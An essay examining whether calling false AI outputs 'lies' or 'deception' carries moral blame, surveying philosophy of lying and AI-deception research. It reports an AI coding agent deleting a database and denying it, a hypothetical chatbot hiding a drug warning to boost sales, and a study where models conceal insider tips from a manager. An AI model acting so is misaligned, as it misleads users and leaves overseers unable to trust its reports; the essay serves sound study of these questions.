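# Does Calling AI Outputs Lies or Deception Carry Unwarranted Moral Judgement?

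## What does it mean to say that a machine lied?

Chatbots and other programs built on large language models sometimes produce false statements, fluently and with no sign of doubt. Engineers mostly call this hallucination, a term that covers fluent output that is false or has no support. Users and headline writers also call it an error, a deception or a lie. These words imply different things. A person who lies normally believes one thing while saying another, wants the hearer to accept it, and deserves some reproach for that. Philosophers, psychologists and AI researchers disagree about whether a machine can meet those conditions, and about whether calling its output a lie falsely accuses the machine or the people who built it.

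Replit, a software company, makes a coding agent that writes and runs code largely on its own. During a test project, the agent erased a live database and then denied having done it. Communications of the ACM's *Would AI Lie to You?* presents the incident alongside the view of James Hendler, a computer scientist at Rensselaer Polytechnic Institute, that no such system can lie. Hendler argues that a lie needs an intention, and an AI system has none of its own. He also thinks the answer depends on the definition of lying and hardly at all on the model. He is at least half right about that, so the definition is worth examining carefully.

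### The three elements of a lie

Philosophers disagree about how to define lying, but the traditional definition has more support than its rivals. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), to lie is to tell another person something one believes is false, intending that they believe it is true. The statement need not actually be false. In Sartre's story *The Wall*, a prisoner named Pablo Ibbieta tells his interrogators that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. Ibbieta thinks this is untrue, but the comrade is there, and the guards arrest him. Under this definition Ibbieta lied, although what he said was true and he deceived nobody about the hiding place.

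Dictionaries do ask for falsity. If it goes back in, a typical lie has three elements:

1. The statement is false.
2. The speaker believes it false.
3. The speaker intends to deceive the hearer.

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay measured how much falsity, the speaker's disbelief and the intention to deceive each count towards a lie for ordinary English speakers. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these elements. In one, a girl who wants to avoid a maths test tells her mother she is sick, and then turns out to have a fever (disbelief and intention, but no falsity). In another, a guest thanks the hostess for a terrific party after a dismal evening, without expecting her to believe it (falsity and disbelief, but no intention to deceive). Participants decided whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. Their two answers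 gave a score from 1 for a very sure "not a lie" to 7 for a very sure "lie", with 4 for those who could not tell.

Coleman and Kay concluded that "lie" has a prototype, a best example from which other cases differ by degrees, rather than a strict checklist (quoted at length in a blog post on the history of English, hellog's *「嘘」のプロトタイプ意味論*, 2016). The story with all three elements scored highest and the story with none scored lowest. In each of nineteen comparisons where one story had all of the other's elements and at least one more, most participants gave the fuller story the higher score. Comparisons between stories that differed in exactly two elements showed that disbelief mattered most, followed by the intention to deceive and then falsity. *Can a Robot Lie?* (Kneer, 2021) reports that 70% of participants in the same study said a speaker had lied when the speaker disbelieved the statement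 and meant to deceive, even though the statement was true.

Falsity has not ranked low in every study. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, ran an adapted version of the eight stories with 102 Indonesian speakers and found that falsity mattered most and disbelief counted for little or nothing. The Indonesian speakers also differed from speakers of other languages on the story of a nurse who mixes up two patients' charts and sincerely tells a doctor the wrong operation. American, Arab and Hungarian participants gave her average scores between 1.94 and 2.97, on the side of honest error, while the Indonesian average was 4.59. Some respondents commented that she had pretended to know, and Adha suspects that the danger to the patient also made people more inclined to judge that she had lied.

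English speakers care about falsity too, more than the 1981 ranking suggests. In *Lying, Fast and Slow*, Turri and Turri gave 125 people a story about a dishonest speaker and made them think for at least thirty seconds before answering. 94% called the speaker's statement a lie when it was false, and 58% did when it happened to be true. Turri and Turri suspect that even 58% is too high, because people who can answer only yes or no may say "yes" to blame the speaker for trying to deceive. Other researchers reply that the wording in some of these experiments pushes participants to focus on whether the statement is true. Either way, some of the people who say "he lied" may be expressing disapproval rather than classifying a statement, and that possibility matters a good deal when the speaker is a machine.

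How much falsity counts toward lying matters less for machines, since the outputs at issue are false anyway. It is harder to say whether a machine can have beliefs and intentions. Kneer regards belief as the easier of the two. An artificial agent can hold information and represent a claim as true or false, which may be enough for disbelief in a thin sense, even if one objects to the word "believes". An intention also requires some awareness of what one is bringing about and something like a desire to bring it about. Kneer suggests that goals or "quasi-desires" could serve as that desire, but Hendler would disagree. They differ largely over what an intention requires, so more examples of false outputs won't settle the disagreement.

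### Lying, deceiving, misleading and being mistaken

Someone can lie without deceiving anyone. If a child knows she has homework and says she has none, she has lied even if nobody believes her. Deceiving someone means giving that person a false belief, and it doesn't require a statement. A householder can deceive a thief by packing a bag as if for a holiday. A true statement can also deceive. In one of Coleman and Kay's stories, a man asks his girlfriend whether she has seen her former boyfriend that week, and she replies that the former boyfriend has been ill for two weeks. This is true, but she met him the night before. Most philosophers would say that she tried to deceive without lying. Staying silent or leaving something out can also deceive, though neither is a lie under the traditional definition.

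Misleading is the broadest of these ideas and means causing a false belief, whether or not anyone intended it. Suppose Steffi tells Paul, correctly, that there is a talk on "Lewis and the Christians" on Friday. She means the philosopher David Lewis, but Paul thinks she means C. S. Lewis, so she has misled him by accident. Many philosophers use "deceive" only when the speaker aimed to cause the false belief, though some also allow inadvertent deception. Under a weaker kind of definition, behaviour is deceptive if misleading others does something useful for the system that produces it. This is called functional deception, and it involves no claim about conscious intention.

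A speaker is mistaken when her own belief is false. The nurse is mistaken, and she also misleads the doctor who relies on her. Some cases are harder to classify as mistake or deceit. Suppose Michael has no idea whether a bridge is safe but convinces Gertrude that it is, and the bridge turns out to be dangerous. The philosopher Thomas Carson counts this as deception, because Michael deliberately caused a false belief that he did not hold himself. It would not be a lie under the traditional definition, which requires Michael to believe that the bridge is unsafe. It is closer to what Harry Frankfurt called bullshit, which is speech made without concern for whether it is true.

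### Wrongness, blame and accountability

"Blame" covers several judgements, and one can apply without the others. The simplest is barely moral. When people say that a hurricane is to blame for a ruined harbour, or a cat for a broken vase, they mean only that it was the cause. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Blame* (2014) sets this causal sense aside and reserves blame proper for moral agents, who can understand and respond to moral reasons. Philosophers dispute exactly which capacities this requires, but the list includes reflection, deliberation and decision-making, all of which a mosquito lacks even when it causes a death.

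Calling an act wrong is different from blaming the person who did it. *Moral Judgments* (Malle, 2021), a review of the psychology, treats these as separate judgements that draw on different information. People who call something morally wrong nearly always have an intentional act in mind. In a random sample of 100 uses of "morally wrong" from a large collection of American English, only one arguably described something unintentional. People also blame others for accidents, and then they consider whether the person could have prevented the harm and had a duty to. A driver who hits someone by accident can still get a good deal of blame for not checking the brakes.

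Judgements of wrongness and blame are harder to separate in the data than in theory. Malle cites studies in which participants rated acts as "wrong", "blameworthy" and "forbidden" in much the same way, though he thinks the format of the questions may have hidden real differences. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, likewise hold that how much the agent's mental state and the outcome matter depends on whether people are judging wrongness, blame or punishment. If "wrong" already suggests an intentional act, then someone who calls a chatbot's answer morally wrong implies something about intention, even if they are careful to blame nobody.

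Accountability is the duty to answer for a harm and put it right, and a party can have that duty without having intended the harm. After the Replit incident, the company's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable, apologised and promised new safety measures. His response did not depend on whether the agent's denial was a lie. An apology on behalf of a company also does not prove that the person making it was at fault.

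### The pharmacy chatbot, an invented case

A language model produces text one small piece at a time. It uses everything in its context (the instructions, documents and conversation so far) to compute how likely each possible next piece is, then adds one and repeats the process. For this reason, James Wilson, an AI ethicist quoted in TechRadar's *Is ChatGPT lying to you?*, calls ChatGPT a "probabilistic word completion system". The description is fair but leaves out a later stage of training, in which developers have people rate alternative answers and then adjust the model to produce more of the kinds of answer that scored well. The ratings reflect what people liked, so if people like confident reassurance and cannot easily check it, training can favour pleasing answers over true ones.

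In a hypothetical case, a customer asks an online pharmacy's chatbot whether two medicines are safe to take together. The chatbot's answer is yes, which is wrong. That answer could have different causes, but the customer would read the same sentence and run the same risk in each case.

- Version A: The model has no correct information. Its training left it with nothing reliable about this pair of medicines, and no document in its context covers them.
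- Version B: The model gives the right answer when a customer asks neutrally. When the customer seems to want reassurance, it gives the wrong one.
- Version C: The correct warning is in the model's context. Its instructions reward sales, and its written reasoning, the working text it generates before the answer, mentions leaving the warning out.

Version A looks most like the nurse's mistake, but the nurse held a false belief, while the model may have nothing that counts as a belief about these medicines. In that respect, Version A resembles the case of Michael and the bridge, except that Michael was trying to convince somebody.

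In version B, ignorance no longer explains the reassuring reply well, because the model answers correctly when asked plainly. But this doesn't show that the model "believed" the medicines were dangerous when it gave that reply. Training on ratings could produce this pattern without anything resembling a plan. The pattern might still qualify as functional deception if training rewarded the misleading answer.

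Version C comes closest to the human prototype, and AI researchers' definitions treat it differently. *Telling FIBS* (2026) aims to detect "knowing falsehoods", statements that a model believes false, and deliberately leaves intention aside. It counts clear evidence in the context as belief, so the warning alone would qualify version C. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025) adapts a psychologist's definition of human deception and keeps the phrase "deliberate attempt", so whether version C qualifies depends largely on how one reads the line about leaving the warning out. *Can LLMs Lie?* (2025) separates lying from hallucination by asking whether the model knows the true answer and has an incentive to give a false one. One of its set-ups, in which a model plays a salesperson who must sell no matter what, resembles the pharmacy case.

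The chatbot's wording also matters in version C. If it had said only that both medicines are popular and in stock, and made no claim about safety, it would not have lied under the traditional definition, however misleading the omission. Hendler holds that when a system withholds something because people set it up to do so, the developer or the company, rather than the model, is hiding it.

The pharmacy's position varies less across the three versions than the chatbot's. In each one, the pharmacy gave customers the chatbot, and a customer who falls ill will want an explanation from the pharmacy whether or not anyone there meant her to believe something false. In which of the three versions did the chatbot lie, and does saying so accuse anyone?

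## Is moral condemnation part of what "lie" and "deceive" mean?

Put as an argument, the objection to saying that a chatbot lied runs like this:

1. To call an output a lie is to imply that whatever produced it did something wrong.
2. Only a moral agent can do wrong in that way.
3. A language model is not a moral agent.
4. So to call a model's output a lie is to make an accusation that the model cannot deserve.

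Steps 2 and 3 depend on what it takes to deserve blame. Step 1 is a claim about language, so it could be false even if no machine could ever deserve blame.

"Lie" could imply wrongdoing as part of its meaning, or only as a suggestion that the speaker can withdraw. "Tom is a bachelor" implies that Tom is unmarried because that is what "bachelor" means, and a speaker cannot take it back. If "lie" implies wrongdoing in this way, every use of the word about a chatbot is an accusation. But someone who answers a party invitation with "I have to work" implies that she isn't coming, and she can still add that she will come afterwards. If the implication of wrongdoing is more like this, a careful speaker can call an output a lie without making an accusation.

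### Grotius and the right to judge freely

Hugo Grotius, a seventeenth-century Dutch jurist, made wrongdoing part of the definition of a lie. In the chapter *What is Lawful in War*, he asks whether a commander may deceive an enemy. He begins with a broad sense of "lie" that is close to the traditional definition. In the strict sense, he says, a lie has something unlawful in its nature because it violates a right of the person addressed. This right is a "liberty of judgment" that people owe one another by a kind of tacit agreement. Grotius thinks speech would have been useless without this obligation.

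For Grotius, the right to judge can lapse, as a debt ends when the creditor releases it, and a deliberate falsehood is then not a lie. Children and "madmen" lack the full power of judging, so a falsehood cannot injure their right to judge. Inventing a reason to console a grieving friend does not injure the friend either, if the friend would certainly take it as a service. Grotius compares this to borrowing someone's property for that person's own benefit, which is not theft if the owner would obviously agree. He also allows a falsehood when it is the only way to save an innocent life. He does not allow false promises, even to an enemy, because a promise gives the other side a new right.

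In 1977, Alan Donagan proposed a similar definition that adds two conditions to the traditional one: the liar must speak freely, and the hearer must be a fully responsible and rational person. Under his definition, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, nobody can lie to a child or to an adult mentally impaired by age or illness. A witness who gives false testimony in fear of her life has not lied either, because she did not speak freely.

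Grotius's definition makes step 1 true, but it may also make the headline "Chatbot lied to customer" false as well as unfair. Under his definition, lying violates an obligation that people owe each other, and a chatbot cannot violate that obligation if it cannot owe anybody anything. Donagan's definition gives the same result if a chatbot cannot act freely. Anyone who accepts either definition can reply, as Hendler does, that the machine did not lie, without discussing accusation.

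Both definitions have awkward results, though. The philosopher Sissela Bok objected that they are too narrow, since a person can surely lie to a would-be murderer, whether or not she ought to. Other critics find them too lax, because a falsehood that no longer counts as a lie may escape criticism it deserves. Suppose a pharmacist knowingly tells two customers that a dangerous combination of medicines is safe, and one of them has advanced dementia. For Grotius, the pharmacist lied only to the customer without dementia, although both run the same risk. He could still condemn the pharmacist for endangering the customer with dementia, but he would need a different name for the offence. People who debate comforting falsehoods in dementia care today generally treat them as a hard moral question, which a definition could hardly settle in advance.

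### Lying as a description

Most philosophers leave morality out of the definition of lying. According to James Mahon's survey for the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most regard "lying is wrong" as a synthetic claim, meaning that its truth doesn't follow from the meanings of the words alone. Even philosophers who think every lie is wrong in some respect tend to keep this out of the definition. Roderick Chisholm and Thomas Feehan, for instance, held that asserting something gives the hearer a right to expect that the speaker believes it, so every lie violates a right. Grotius would have made that violation a condition for lying, but Chisholm and Feehan did not.

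Some definitions of lying are hard to classify as moralised or neutral. Chisholm and Feehan call lying a breach of faith, and David Simpson writes that it involves "a certain sort of betrayal", because the liar invites trust by appearing sincere. Neither definition includes wrongness as a condition, but the word "betrayal" suggests disapproval.

Immanuel Kant, the best-known opponent of lying, defended an unconditional duty to tell the truth. In 1797 the French writer Benjamin Constant complained that such a duty would make society impossible. He had in mind a German philosopher who thought it would be a crime to lie to a murderer who asks whether the friend he is pursuing is hiding in our house. Constant thought we owe the truth only to those who have a right to it. His view resembles Grotius's, except that Constant makes this right a condition of the duty rather than part of the meaning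 of "lie". On Constant's view, a falsehood told to the murderer is therefore a lie, but a permissible one.

Kant, in *On a Supposed Right to Tell Lies from Benevolent Motives* (reproduced by Distant Reader), replied that no such exception exists. He defines a lie merely as an intentionally untruthful declaration to another person, and thinks the definition doesn't need the jurists' further condition that the declaration harm somebody. He then argues that a lie always does harm, if not to any individual then to humanity in general, because it corrupts the source of right. Mertens (2016), in *On Kant's Duty to Speak the Truth*, explains that Kant took truthfulness to be a strict legal duty because a state governed by law depends on it, but thinks Kant's position cannot be saved. On this reading, someone who rejects Kant's conclusion disagrees with him about morality and is using the word "lie"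 correctly.

Kant may have been less neutral than this passage suggests. Philosophy Talk's *Kant on Lying to Robots, Part II* (2020) reports how three Kant scholars, Allen Wood, Eric Wilson and Anna Wehofsits, responded when asked whether Kant would forbid lying to a robot that comes to the door looking for innocent people in hiding. They argue that Kant used "lie" as a technical term, only for knowing falsehoods that also dishonour something morally important, such as the speaker's duty to herself or the system of law. In an example from Kant's lectures that supports their reading, a thief grabs a man by the throat and asks where he keeps his money. Kant holds that "I have no money" is not a lie, because the thief has no right to demand the truth. If the scholars are right, Kant's view is closer to Grotius's than his essay suggests. But Kant's technical use of a German word cannot settle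 what English speakers mean by "lie".

Bok is a clearer example of the neutral approach. She defines a lie as "any intentionally deceptive message that is stated", which contains no moral term, and then argues for a very strong moral presumption against lying. According to *Sissela Bok on lying and moral choice in private and public life*, she asks what it would be like to live where truth-telling was not the common practice and nobody could trust anything they heard or read. Other considerations can outweigh a presumption, so Bok can say without contradiction that someone lied and was right to. Her point about trust also applies to falsehoods from machines, since a customer who cannot rely on a pharmacy's chatbot has lost something valuable even if the chatbot is incapable of wrongdoing.

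### "Lie" as a thick term

A purely descriptive definition might still leave out part of what a word conveys. Philosophers call words like "cruel", "rude" and "courageous" thick terms because they describe an act and evaluate it at once. "Wrong" is a thin term because it condemns an act but conveys little else about it. Bernard Williams, who introduced this terminology, is among the philosophers who count "lie" as thick.

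Everyone in the debate agrees that a speaker who uses a thick term normally conveys an evaluation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* describes a long dispute about how. On the semantic view, the evaluation is part of what the sentence literally expresses, so someone who calls an act cruel but denies that it was bad in any way contradicts himself. On pragmatic views, hearers infer the evaluation from how people generally use the word. Pekka Väyrynen, who wrote the entry, defends a pragmatic view. He thinks that the main point of calling a show lewd is to describe it, and that the disapproval is a background assumption that people who use the word are known to make.

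Other philosophers compare the evaluation to a presupposition. Someone who says "I don't regret joining the party" takes for granted that they joined, without asserting it. The evaluation could also be a conventional implicature, like the contrast in "tall but agile". The word "but" suggests that agility is unexpected in a tall person, yet the description is true of anyone who is both tall and agile.

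Some of the evidence comes from people who reject the evaluation a word carries. Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say that Isolde is chaste, and just as reluctant to say that Isolde is not chaste or to ask whether she is, because the denial and the question also seem to treat chastity as a virtue. This is a problem for the semantic view, since a negated sentence or a question does not normally commit the speaker to what the plain sentence expresses.

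Hendler's objection to "the AI lied" does not follow this pattern. He is willing to use the word in a denial and say that no AI system can lie. This suggests that he objects to the description, particularly the intention that "lie" attributes to the speaker, rather than to a moral judgement attached to the word. Step 1 of the argument is therefore hardly needed for an objector like him.

### What the cancellation test can prove

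Paul Grice devised a test for distinguishing what a sentence literally means from what a speaker merely suggests by saying it. The speaker says the sentence and then explicitly denies the apparent suggestion. If she does not contradict herself, the suggestion was not part of the literal meaning. Willemsen and Reuter (2021) applied this test to thick terms in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*. Participants read sentences of the form "Amy's behaviour was rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about it", and rated from 1 to 9 how far the speaker contradicted herself. The analysis covered 779 people, each of whom saw only one type of sentence.

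| Type of sentence | Example | What the speaker then denied saying | Average rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal meaning | "This is a couch" | It is a piece of furniture | 7.33 |
| Negative thick term | "Amy's behavior last week was rude" | Something negative about her behaviour | 7.29 |
| Positive thick term | "Amy's behavior last week was friendly" | Something positive about her behaviour | 5.98 |
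| General suggestion | "Zoe ate some of the cookies" | She did not eat all of them | 3.04 |
| Suggestion that depends on context | "This chocolate is good value-for-money" | We should buy it | 2.70 |

Negative thick terms were about as hard to cancel as literal meaning, and Willemsen and Reuter conclude that their results favour the semantic view. They did not test "lie" or "deceive". The nearest words on their list were "manipulative", which scored 6.93 when it described behaviour, and "honest", which scored 5.12, making it the easiest to cancel of the twelve thick terms. They suggest this may be because people easily think of occasions when honesty was a mistake, for instance because politeness mattered more. They are cautious about this explanation because positive terms were also easier to cancel when they described a person's whole character, where such exceptions should matter less.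 If the explanation is right, "lie" should be easier to cancel than "cruel", because on many of the occasions when honesty was a mistake, a lie would have been better.

A high rating doesn't prove that the evaluation is part of the literal meaning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on thick concepts points out that presuppositions and conventional implicatures are also hard to deny outright. A speaker may still be able to withdraw an evaluation less bluntly. "Isolde is chaste, but I'm not saying that's good" sounds wrong, but "Whether or not it's a good thing, Isolde is chaste" may be acceptable. If it is, the approval is probably not part of the literal meaning of "chaste".

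We can coherently say "She lied, and rightly" of someone who misdirected the murderer in Constant's example, so "lie" does not mean "wrong, all things considered". This does not show that the word is neutral, because the lie could still have been bad in a way that saving a life outweighed. "It was cruel, but it was the right thing to do" is also coherent, even though "cruel" is a clear example of a thick term, one that evaluates as well as describes.

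A better test sentence would deny that there was anything bad about the lie. Jacobo's wife asks him whether her new dress looks good, and he says yes, although he thinks it is ugly. "Jacobo lied, and there was nothing bad about it" may be mistaken, as Kant would presumably have thought, but it doesn't sound like a contradiction. "Whether or not there was anything wrong with it, he lied" sounds more natural still. "It was cruel, and there was nothing bad about it" is much harder to accept. These are judgements about a few sentences rather than experimental results, but they suggest that "lie" normally conveys condemnation and that a speaker can withdraw it.

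"It deceived the user, but nothing is to blame" is also coherent, but this shows at most that a deception need not have a culprit, not that it need not be bad. Even that depends on how the hearer understands "deceived". She will accept the sentence easily if she takes the word loosely, as in "my eyes deceived me". But she may find it strange if she thinks "deceived" means that the system intended to cause a false belief, because we can ordinarily blame things that form such intentions.

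The sentence "The chatbot lied, but it did nothing wrong" raises a similar difficulty, because it may sound odd for reasons that have little to do with morality. On the traditional definition, saying that the chatbot lied implies that it had a belief and an intention, but the most natural reason for excusing a chatbot is that it has neither. Excusing it for that reason would undermine the claim that it lied. Sentences about human liars, whose beliefs and intentions are not in doubt, are a safer test of whether moral condemnation is part of what "lie" means.

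Step 1 therefore seems true of what speakers normally convey when they say "lie", but doubtful as a claim about what the word means. This weakens the argument without defeating it, because an unqualified headline such as "Chatbot lied to customer" will still normally convey an accusation. An engineer who uses the same verb in a report, after explaining that she blames nobody, need not be accusing the model of anything.

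### Deception without a wrongdoer

People use "lie" more narrowly than for any insincerity they dislike. In *Can a Question Be a Lie?* (Viebahn, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021), participants could classify an act as misleading or deceptive instead of as a lie. They still called some insincere questions lies, such as "Did you know that John owns a Mercedes?" from a speaker who knows John doesn't own one, but they did not apply the word to clear cases of misleading or deceiving. This partly answers the worry that people say "lie" only because an experiment gives them no other way to express disapproval.

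Philosophers disagree about whether lying is worse than other ways of deceiving. In an example that Viebahn and colleagues discuss, a dying woman asks her doctor whether her son is well. The doctor saw him in good health the day before but knows that he has since been killed. Many philosophers think the lie "Your son is fine" is worse than the true but misleading "I saw your son yesterday and he was fine", though both answers give the woman the same false belief. Others, including Williams, see no moral difference. If lying is at least commonly thought to be worse, that would help explain why "lie" sounds harsher than "deceive".

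"Deceive" can also be used without accusing anyone. If a white object looks red in a certain light, a person who says that the light deceived her is not blaming it. People also say that they were deceived by an optical illusion, or by a moth whose wings look like bark. By contrast, "the light lied to me" is plainly a figure of speech. Even Grotius, who thought a lie in the strict sense always violated someone's rights, considered many deceptions permissible. When the Romans were besieged in the Capitol, they threw loaves of bread into the enemy's camp so that nobody would think they were starving. Grotius treats this as a lawful stratagem.

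Biologists use "deception" for animal signals, and they define it without mentioning intentions. Female fireflies of the genus *Photuris* imitate the flashes with which females of other species answer their males, and eat the males that approach. William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki, in *The Evolution of Animal Communication* (2005), count a signal as deceptive when three conditions hold:

- The receiver registers something from the signaller, here a flash.
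- The receiver responds in a way that benefits the signaller and would be appropriate if the signal meant what it usually means. The male flies towards the flash, as he should if a mate is there.
- What the signal usually means is not the case. There is no mate.

In *Signals* (2010), the philosopher Brian Skyrms restates the idea in terms of probability. A signal carries misinformation if it raises the probability of a false state of affairs or lowers the probability of the true one. Suppose nine out of ten such flashes come from real mates. A flash then raises the probability that a mate is present to 90%, even when a predator sent it. For Skyrms, misinformation becomes deception when the sender produces it systematically and it benefits the sender and harms the receiver.

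That last condition excludes some cases that most people would call deception. Grotius mentions a physician who tricked a stubborn patient into a cure, which left the patient better off. Marc Artiga and Cédric Paternotte, in *Deception: A Functional Account* (2018), drop the requirement that the deceiver gain and the target lose. They count a signal as deceptive if its function, roughly what natural selection favoured it for doing, is to cause misinformation. On their account, the predator's flash is deceptive even when the male firefly it lures escapes and the predator gains nothing.

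One can object that this is a different concept under the same name. Philosophers who require an intention would say that the firefly's flash misleads the male, if he has beliefs, but doesn't deceive him. The two concepts also support different conclusions. If a friend deceived me, I can conclude that she meant me to be wrong and could have been honest with me, and I can reasonably resent it. If a firefly deceived its prey, I can conclude something about the history of its species. But both concepts apply to behaviour that exploits a receiver's reliance on signals, and both distinguish that from an accident. The philosopher David Livingstone Smith defines even lying by its function, as behaviour that serves to give others false information or to deprive them of true information. By that definition the firefly lies, though few English speakers would say so. "Deceive" seems to have an established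 use that doesn't require intention, but "lie" would have to acquire one.

The objection shows how someone could mistake one concept for the other, though not that the biological use is illegitimate. Suppose that training favoured the false reassurance in version B of the pharmacy example because it misled people into giving it high ratings. A researcher could then call the answer deceptive in something like Artiga and Paternotte's sense. Step 1 would be false of that description, because it attributes no wrong to the model. But a customer who reads that "the chatbot deceived users" may think it does. The chatbot addressed her in sentences, as a pharmacist would, so she has little reason to think of the biological sense unless the researcher explains it.

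## What has to be shown before an output can be called deceptive?

Even if the researcher explains which sense of "deceived" she means and adds that she is accusing nobody, her description of the chatbot's output as deceptive could still be inaccurate. The evidence she needs depends on her definition. AI researchers use several, and the pharmacy chatbot's output counts as deceptive under some but not others.

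### Definitions with and without intention

*AI Deception* (Park, Goldstein and colleagues, 2023) defines deception as systematically causing false beliefs in others as a way of achieving something other than telling the truth. The definition does not require a system to literally have beliefs or goals, because it is hard to say whether AI systems have any. Bluffing by a poker program qualifies, and so does sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Version B of the pharmacy case, in which the chatbot answers wrongly only when a customer seems to want reassurance, would probably qualify too.

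The weak point in Park and colleagues' definition is the phrase "as a way of". The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, thinks such wording arguably brings intention back in, although Park and colleagues say readers need not take it literally. Taken loosely, the phrase covers too much. A model that repeats a popular misconception simply because it was common in the training text causes false beliefs systematically, and one can usually find some outcome, such as sounding fluent, that the repetition served. The word "systematically" also excludes a single well-timed falsehood. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), counts only false beliefs that secure an outcome beneficial to the system itself. This definition is narrower but hard to apply, because a sale benefits the pharmacy and it is unclear what would benefit a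 chatbot.

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues kept intention as a requirement and tried to make it measurable. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), they hold that deceiving someone means intentionally causing them to hold a false belief that the deceiver does not share. They express this definition mathematically using structural causal games, which diagram how players' choices and other events influence one another. *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (2023) illustrates the test of intention with a war game. A defender is usually strong but occasionally weak, and the attacker attacks only if the defender retreats. The defender therefore does best by holding its ground even when weak. If the attacker were never going to attack, the defender would switch to the honest policy of retreating when weak. The purpose of the bluff was therefore to keep the attacker away, and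 in that sense the defender intended that result.

This account treats belief and intention as patterns of behaviour, so a machine could have both without being conscious. It also requires only that the deceiver not believe the claim, rather than disbelieve it, so Michael deceived Gertrude even though he had no idea whether the bridge was safe. But the definition leaves out misleading habits. If the chatbot in version B would reassure worried customers whether or not anything depended on their believing it, it would not count as deceptive, although it misleads them just as badly. The test is also hard to apply outside a game. When there are two moves and known payoffs, we can work out what the defender would have done instead, but an open conversation has no such list of alternatives.

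Tarsney drops the requirement of intention. He expects the dispute over whether AI systems have mental states to last, and thinks that even if it ended, it would still be hard to find out what a particular system believed or intended. More importantly, a system that can persuade people to buy a harmful product is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He therefore judges a statement by its effect on the listener. It is deceptive about some question if it tends to move her beliefs further from those she would endorse if she had seen all the publicly available information on the question and had enough time to think, conditions he calls "semi-ideal".

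Suppose a customer starts out 50% confident that two medicines are safe together, and would settle on 5% after seeing everything relevant. A chatbot that raises her confidence to 90% has deceived her. A statement can also be deceptive if it moves her in the right direction but too far. If she would have settled on 60%, a statement that takes her from 50% to 95% leaves her 35 points away instead of 10.

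This standard requires nothing of the model's internal state, so it covers version A, where the model has no correct information. Most people would call that a mistake, and Tarsney describes deception in his sense as a form of misleadingness. More strangely, an accurate statement about a vaccine could count as deceptive if it reassured someone who would still distrust the vaccine after reading all the evidence, because the standard depends on what the listener would conclude and not on what is true. Tarsney prefers this kind of standard because one based on what is true could let developers conceal side effects to give users the "right" belief. Since only public information counts, a chatbot that hides a warning known only to the pharmacy might not be deceptive.

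Taylor and Bergen (2025), in *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?*, also avoid intention, with a definition adapted from research on animal signals. They call an output deceptive if it meets two conditions:

- It communicates the opposite of a truth that was available to the model, either from its training data or in its context.
- It would help the model carry out its instructions if a trusting, rational recipient acted on it.

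Version C fits this definition well, since the warning is in the context and the instructions reward sales. Version A does not fit, because the model had no access to the truth. Version B is harder to classify. The model can produce the right answer, but the benefit of reassuring people came from ratings during training, and the pharmacy's instructions may not mention it. The definition would also count an output as deceptive if the model misread the warning and the mistake happened to help sales. It leaves out misleading omissions, such as a reply that mentions only that both medicines are popular.

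### From a misleading output to a deceptive mechanism

Imagine a machine that tosses two coins. The first decides whether it prints "I will trade on insider information" or "I will not". The second decides whether it prints "I will tell the user" or "I will not tell the user". A quarter of the time, it prints that it will trade and will not tell the user. Nothing in the machine connects the concealment to the trade, even though the output looks like a plan to deceive.

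Yakov Shkolnikov's *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (September 2026) uses this example to argue that researchers often infer too much from a model's output. The paper separates claims that people tend to conflate when they see a single misleading output, and tests them on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. Anyone can download and run these models, so Shkolnikov could read the scores they gave to possible answers before the software selected one.

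A model can give a misleading answer even when it scored another answer higher, because the software around it often chooses among the likelier words partly at random. Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions that the log settled. The usual settings left a false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one sampled answer in five was false, and some of the false answers came out even though the model had scored the true one higher. A screenshot of one false reply is therefore weak evidence of which answer the model scored higher, and running the same question many times gives better evidence.

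A model's preference for a false answer does not show that it prefers the answer because misleading someone would be useful. The model may just be wrong. To separate the two, Shkolnikov adapted a well-known stock-trading scenario. The model plays Alpha, a trading system that receives a confidential tip about a merger and trades on it. Amy, a manager, then asks whether Alpha received any non-public information before the trade. In one version Amy already knows about the tip, so a denial cannot fool her. In another she knows only what Alpha reports. When no money depended on the answer, Amy's ignorance of the tip strengthened the preference for denial by 33 percentage points in Gemma and by 13 in Qwen.

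That is evidence that the chance of misleading Amy affected the answer. But these averages combine two wordings of the question that gave very different results. When "yes" was the honest answer, the differences were 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen. When Shkolnikov reversed the question so that "no" was honest, they fell to 8 points and 1 point. This is not enough to conclude that either model has a stable tendency to deceive.

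Even if a model is more likely to mislead when doing so is useful, it may not have devised the strategy. Someone who reads out a misleading script may fool the audience, but whoever wrote it devised the strategy. Shkolnikov compared two prompts that gave Alpha a goal and a reason to conceal the tip. One also spelled out the tactic of crediting the trade to public analysis and leaving out the source. Spelling out the tactic raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. Models might still be able to devise such tactics, but concealment without a script would not prove that they had, because their training text is full of people concealing things.

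Shkolnikov's definition of deceit requires an intention to mislead, but allows the objective behind it to come from outside the system. That seems right, since a pharmacist who knowingly follows a false sales script deceives her customers even though she didn't write it. Where the strategy came from matters more for deciding who is responsible than for deciding whether the output is deceptive.

The pharmacy case gives different answers at each step:

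| Question | Version A: no correct information | Version B: right when asked neutrally, wrong when the customer wants reassurance | Version C: warning in context, instructions reward sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model prefer the false answer? | Unknown from one reply | Probably, if the pattern recurs over many runs | Unknown from one reply, though the reasoning suggests it |
| Did the usefulness of misleading affect that preference? | No sign of it | Not shown; the customer's tone may be enough to trigger the answer | Plausible; remove the sales reward, or say that the customer has already read the warning, and see whether the answer changes |
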